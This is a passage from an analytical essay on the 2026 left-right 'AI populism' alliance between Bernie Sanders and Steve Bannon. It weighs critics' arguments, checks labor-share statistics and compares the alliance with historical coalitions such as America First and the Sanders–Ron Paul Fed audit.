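Sanders belongs to the first type. Hayward (2026) noticed in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle* that Sanders moved in early 2026 from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs". Sanders also used that phrase when writing for Fox News, whose audience is mostly conservative.

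Bannon fits the second type, with the Chinese Communist Party as the third group. He complains that American companies sell China chips and let it exploit American technology. His demand for a cutoff is therefore part of the same argument as his attack on the oligarchs, and he could not easily drop it to please Sanders.

Jan-Werner Müller defines populism more strictly in *What Is Populism?* (2016). He argues that populists claim that they alone represent the real people and that their opponents have no legitimate place in politics. Attacking billionaires is not enough to make someone a populist by this definition, and a senator who wants Congress to vote on superintelligence may not qualify. Most commentators on AI use the word in the looser sense.

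### Reich's case for a common cause

Reich, a Berkeley professor who was Bill Clinton's labor secretary, wrote the syndicated column *The rise of AI populism* (2026). The Mining Journal, a Michigan newspaper, ran it on September 23. He begins by wrongly claiming that Sanders and Bannon demanded a stop to AI and its data centers, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

Reich believes that the most powerful force in American politics is fury at a system people think is rigged against them, and that AI has become "Exhibit A". Until recently, he writes, both parties mostly avoided criticizing the corporate elites who paid for their campaigns. Trump's Republicans directed the fury at immigrants and other scapegoats, and most Democrats directed it at Trump. Reich thinks this may be changing, because workers see giant corporations prospering while they themselves are not.

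Reich's main evidence is labor's share of income. He writes that wages fell to a record low of 52.9 percent of the total economy in mid-2026, from above 65 percent in 1947. He was right about the record, but his figure was slightly out of date. It was the government's first estimate for the second quarter, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) had lowered it to 52.8 percent nearly three weeks before the column ran. In November, Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported a third-quarter share of 53.0 percent, again the lowest on record, so the bureau must have raised its second-quarter figure by then.

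He was less exact about what the number measures. It covers nonfarm businesses rather than the whole economy, and it counts benefits as well as wages. The other 47 percent includes taxes on production and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so not all of it goes to investors and owners. Workers' share is even lower in a measure that covers the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of national income went to pay and benefits.

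Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If a business's output rises from $100 to $110 and its workers' pay rises from $54 to $58, they earn more, but their share drops from 54 to 52.7 percent. Something similar happened in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when output per hour rose 2.1 percent and hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output had grown much faster, rising 17.8 percent in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

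So Reich has good evidence that owners have been doing better than workers, but it shows little about AI. The share was already below its 1947 level in early 2000, at 63.9 percent, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and much of the later decline came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. GDN Online attributed the long decline to weaker unions and globalization, with automation and "potentially" AI as more recent causes.

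Reich predicts that AI will cause far more inequality. He was surer of this in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), a July column that Sanders's Senate office republished. In it, he treated the destruction of millions of jobs as already on its way. He may be right, but by the end of October companies had attributed far fewer layoffs than that to AI.

Other writers who share his view of the elite were more careful about its effect on public opinion. *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, on the left-leaning site Talking Points Memo, expressed surprise at the hostility to AI across ages and political persuasions, and raised the question of how much of it was "anti-oligarchic sentiment". It suggested that AI had become a symbol of a society in which a few technology billionaires make the big decisions, but warned that what makes logical sense may have little to do with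 what people feel. The economist Paul Krugman, introducing an essay that discusses how oligarchy could steer AI in destructive directions, called that discussion speculation.

In *DC insider*, Reich called for regulation of AI, a basic income for people who lose their jobs, and much wider ownership of stocks. He also warned that unless the country acts soon, mass anger could produce more Trumps "or worse". Even if he is right about the anger, it might not lead to the policies he wants, because people who blame an elite for their troubles could vote for Sanders's remedies or for a nationalist who promises to punish China.

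### Advice to the Democrats

Several left-wing writers saw AI populism mainly as an opportunity for the Democratic Party. In April, The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* (2026) argued that the party needed a leader who wasn't afraid of looking like a Luddite or an enemy of business, and that Sanders had taken on that role. Common Dreams' *Is AI the Final Populist Tipping Point?* (2026), published six days after the assembly, said Democrats faced a choice between "AI-fueled economic populism" and "the siren song of big money". A week later, the same site's *Wanted* (2026) called for an organized movement against the AI oligarchs, on the grounds that Americans had built great movements against corporate power before.

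Some Democrats had made that choice months earlier. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported in May that Elizabeth Warren wanted new taxes on wealth and data centers so the public would share AI's gains. Graham Platner, then the front-runner for the party's Senate nomination in Maine, had opened his campaign by calling the oligarchy "the enemy".

AI money also supported candidates who favored regulation, such as Alex Bores in New York, so the choice between populism and money was less simple than Common Dreams suggested. Taking such money would have made it harder for a Democrat to run against AI billionaires, but refusing all of it would have meant turning down help from people who wanted stronger rules.

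Hayward thought an anti-AI coalition could draw on higher electricity prices, worries about privacy and opposition to local building projects, as well as lost jobs. He expected the angriest people to be graduates whose degrees no longer protected them. He cited a Tufts University paper suggesting that job losses would mostly hit cities such as New York, San Francisco and Boston. If so, AI could make people in Democratic cities much angrier than people in Republican towns, which would give the left a cause without many allies on the right. Hayward admitted that AI might change much less than its makers expect, but he thought the anger already mattered politically.

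### Kishore's objection to the shared platform

Kishore, national secretary of the small Trotskyist Socialist Equality Party, wrote the World Socialist Web Site article on the assembly. He argues that opposition to Trump and the political establishment is growing, and that Sanders and the union leaders are steering it toward the far right by treating people like Bannon and Amy Kremer as legitimate partners. He thinks the aim is to "disorient and demobilize" that opposition.

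This is hard to believe as an account of Sanders's motives. He attacked Trump from the same stage, and his "Fighting Oligarchy" tour had campaigned for Democrats against Trump's party. The site's low opinion of him also predates any cooperation with Bannon, so Kishore would probably have objected to Sanders at almost any event. Rye and Grey (2025), in *Sanders’ “Fighting Oligarchy” tour*, had called the tour a "political trap" that served the Democratic Party.

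But Sanders could help the far right without meaning to. *Protest Alone Won't Stop Fascism*, a socialist essay from 2017, argued that when the left spreads confused ideas, the far right can adapt them for its own purposes, and it gave Bannon's attacks on free trade as an example. Someone who trusts Sanders and hears Bannon attack the same oligarchs a few minutes later may become more willing to listen to Bannon on immigration.

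People sometimes join such campaigns without knowing much about who runs them, as Renee Spaziani did when she helped organize one of Kremer's data center protests. But Sanders did not lead her there, and one person's story can't show that anyone's politics moved to the right. Kishore's central claim is a prediction about what Sanders's followers will do next.

Kishore asks readers to compare the word "pro-human" in the event's name with a promise by Marsha Blackburn, who spoke there, to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". The assembly's participants disagree about how the government should treat millions of human beings, and FLI could bring them together only by leaving that question out.

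The organizers answered in the event's billing, which promised to bring together "different political perspectives" to develop a common position on AI. Randi Weingarten had already explained that lawmakers find a mixed group harder to ignore than a union acting alone. That is a good reason to cooperate on a bill, but it doesn't fully answer Kishore. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal could work on child safety in the Senate without FLI presenting Bannon to a television audience as courageous.

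A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on AI safety, went further and called "ideological discomfort" essential. The post, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, argued that the populist movement would happen regardless, so reformers and grassroots activists should work together and try to direct it. It cited as a precedent the conservative president who passed the Civil Rights Act, but Lyndon Johnson, who signed the act in 1964, was a liberal Democrat. The history still helps the argument a little, because 27 of the Senate's 33 Republicans voted to end the filibuster against the bill, and that vote would have failed without them.

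### Where FLI's money came from

Kishore also accuses FLI of getting its money from the billionaires its speakers denounced. Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin did both give to FLI, but only Musk clearly fits that description, since Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency and does not run an AI company. Kishore adds that Musk sat on FLI's board, but FLI listed him as an outside adviser, a weaker connection.

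A donor who controlled FLI would be unlikely to pay for a campaign to ban what his own company is trying to build. This argument is weaker if the company is behind its competitors. Musk signed FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, and a pause would have given him time to catch up with OpenAI. That doesn't show that FLI wrote the letter for his benefit, but a campaign against oligarchs should expect people to ask whether it did.

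The most damaging item in the World Socialist Web Site article is FLI's 2022 offer of $100,000 to the foundation of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish publication that spreads conspiracy theories about Jews. FLI said in January 2023 that it had rejected the grant after looking into the group and had paid nothing. Failing to check the group before making the offer was a serious mistake, but the offer is poor evidence that FLI sympathizes with the far right.

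### Norman Thomas and America First

The American left has argued before about whether to ally with the right. On May 23, 1941, Norman Thomas, who had run for president four times as a Socialist, spoke beside the aviator Charles Lindbergh at a rally in Madison Square Garden. The America First Committee had organized the rally to keep the United States out of the Second World War. At its height, the committee had about 800,000 members, including pacifists, Midwestern progressives, conservative businessmen and some open admirers of Hitler.

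The committee failed to stop Congress from approving military aid to Britain, but it had some influence. In August 1941, its supporters lobbied hard against a bill to keep draftees in the army, which passed the House by 203 votes to 202. A month later, Lindbergh said in a speech in Des Moines that Jews were among the groups pushing the country into war. Thomas stopped speaking at the committee's rallies. The committee dissolved days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

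Thomas shared the stage with Lindbergh for a cause he had supported all his life, and doing so didn't make him a supporter of Lindbergh's other views. But he couldn't control what Lindbergh said next, and people remembered them together. Sanders runs a similar risk. Bannon hosts a show for hours every week, and Sanders's opponents can set anything Bannon says there about immigrants or Jews beside a photograph from September 15.

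The comparison has limits, because America First had members and chapters and its speakers campaigned together, while Sanders and Bannon gave consecutive speeches and belong to no common group.

### Conservatives who agreed with Sanders

On the right, cooperation with Sanders raised the opposite worry, that conservatives were helping a socialist. *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, an article in The Blaze by a supporter of limited government and free markets, expressed surprise at agreeing with Sanders that Congress and the media were paying too little attention to AI. The Blaze's founder, Glenn Beck, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

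The writer resolved the discomfort by replacing the division between left and right with "citizens versus the systems built to control them". Sanders could fully agree if those systems belong to technology companies, but a believer in limited government might also include the federal Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders's bill would create.

Bannon addressed the problem briefly at the assembly, saying that he and Sanders were trying to rise above partisanship. Others on his side kept more distance from the left. Humans First had dropped its mixed identity and called itself conservative, though a critic at the Lexington Institute still doubted that it was. Kremer has more to lose from that suspicion than Sanders has from Kishore's article, because Kremer speaks for a movement loyal to Trump.

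### A common enemy without a common remedy

Reporters, more than columnists, argued that the alliance was shallow. In *Bernie Sanders og Steve Bannon har en felles fiende*, published in the Norwegian left-wing newspaper Klassekampen, Grasaas-Stavenes (2026) wrote that the two men feared AI but had entirely different solutions. Javaid and Huo drew a similar contrast for American readers, as did Shepard and Birnbaum.

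This description is the best-supported claim in the debate, because anyone can check it by comparing the speeches. But it does not show that the alliance will fail. Mudde's account of populism suggests that left and right populists will nearly always agree more about the enemy than about the remedy, and alliances between them have sometimes succeeded anyway. One did in the 2025 vote on state AI laws, though the allies only had to block a proposal.

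Sanders has been in a harder left-right alliance. After the 2008 bailouts, he and Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican congressman from Texas, introduced bills to open the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to a full audit. Paul wanted to abolish the Fed and had just published a book called *End the Fed*, while Sanders wanted a central bank that did more for working people. They could work together despite this disagreement because both wanted to know which banks had received the money.

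More than 300 members of the House cosponsored Paul's bill, but the Fed and the White House objected that a full audit would let politicians interfere with interest rates. In May 2010, Sanders narrowed his proposal to a single audit of the Fed's emergency lending. The Senate passed it 96 to 0, and on the same day it rejected a version closer to Paul's by 62 votes to 37. Paul accused Sanders of selling out.

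The narrow version worked. In December 2010, the Fed published details of about 21,000 transactions. In July 2011, government auditors reported that emergency loans had peaked at more than $1 trillion and recommended stricter conflict-of-interest rules. The alliance accomplished little beyond this, and the Fed kept its powers.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a law that requires a company to open its records after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI did voluntarily in the summer of 2026. People who want to ban superintelligence and people who only distrust Sam Altman could both vote for it. The law would not slow AI development, and Sanders would have to accept, as he did in 2010, that his partners might call it a betrayal.

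A later alliance shows that a president can block a left-right coalition even when it wins in Congress. In 2019, Sanders and Mike Lee, a conservative Republican from Utah, won votes in both chambers to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. Trump vetoed the measure, and the Senate failed to override the veto.

### Bad laws and a lead for China

Libertarian and industry critics are more concerned about the laws that might follow than about Sanders and Bannon appearing together. Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, titled her 2026 article on Sanders and AI *No One Can Control the Future*. The idea goes back at least to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. On this view, a government that tries to plan a fast-moving technology will forbid useful things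 it could not foresee.

Hayek's argument is good against detailed planning, and there is much to criticize in Sanders's proposals. His superintelligence bill, for example, would probably outlaw AI systems that people already use. But uncertainty about the future can also be a reason not to leave companies alone, because if no one can foresee what a system will do, its maker can't promise that it will be safe. Hayek's argument also assumes that people can notice and correct mistakes, while supporters of a ban fear a mistake that no one could correct.

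The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that calls to regulate AI came from both sincere believers and executives who wanted the government to protect them from competitors. He borrowed the idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that bans on selling alcohol were supported by Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and by bootleggers, who made money from the ban. Andreessen thought that the bootleggers usually win.

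Bannon is similarly suspicious of the executives, though he and Andreessen want opposite policies. The theory applies well to licensing, because Sanders's bill would require companies to obtain a charter after the pause, and a large laboratory could afford the lawyers and tests more easily than a new one. But the theory doesn't fit the pause well, since a pause would stop the largest companies' most important work. Andreessen's objection also applies to him, since he invests in AI companies and helps fund the super PAC network Leading the Future.

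He ended his essay by arguing that the greatest risk was Beijing winning global dominance in AI. How far China would get during an American pause depends on the length of the pause, on chips and on whether China would join. The warning also applies to only half of the alliance, since Sanders would pause American laboratories without waiting for Beijing, whereas Bannon wants to cut China off first. Pressure from Bannon's followers could therefore make it harder for China to catch up, even if it also slowed American companies.

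A politics built on enemies may encourage violence, a risk that neither Mangu-Ward's title nor Andreessen's theory addresses. Hayward reported that attackers struck Altman's house twice in the spring of 2026, once with a Molotov cocktail and once with a gun. A suspect in the first attack had posted online about killing technology executives. Two attacks don't show that speeches against oligarchs cause violence, and most people angry about AI haven't been violent. But Sanders and Bannon both describe a small group of very rich men as a threat to everyone's future, and some of their listeners may take that more literally than either man intends.
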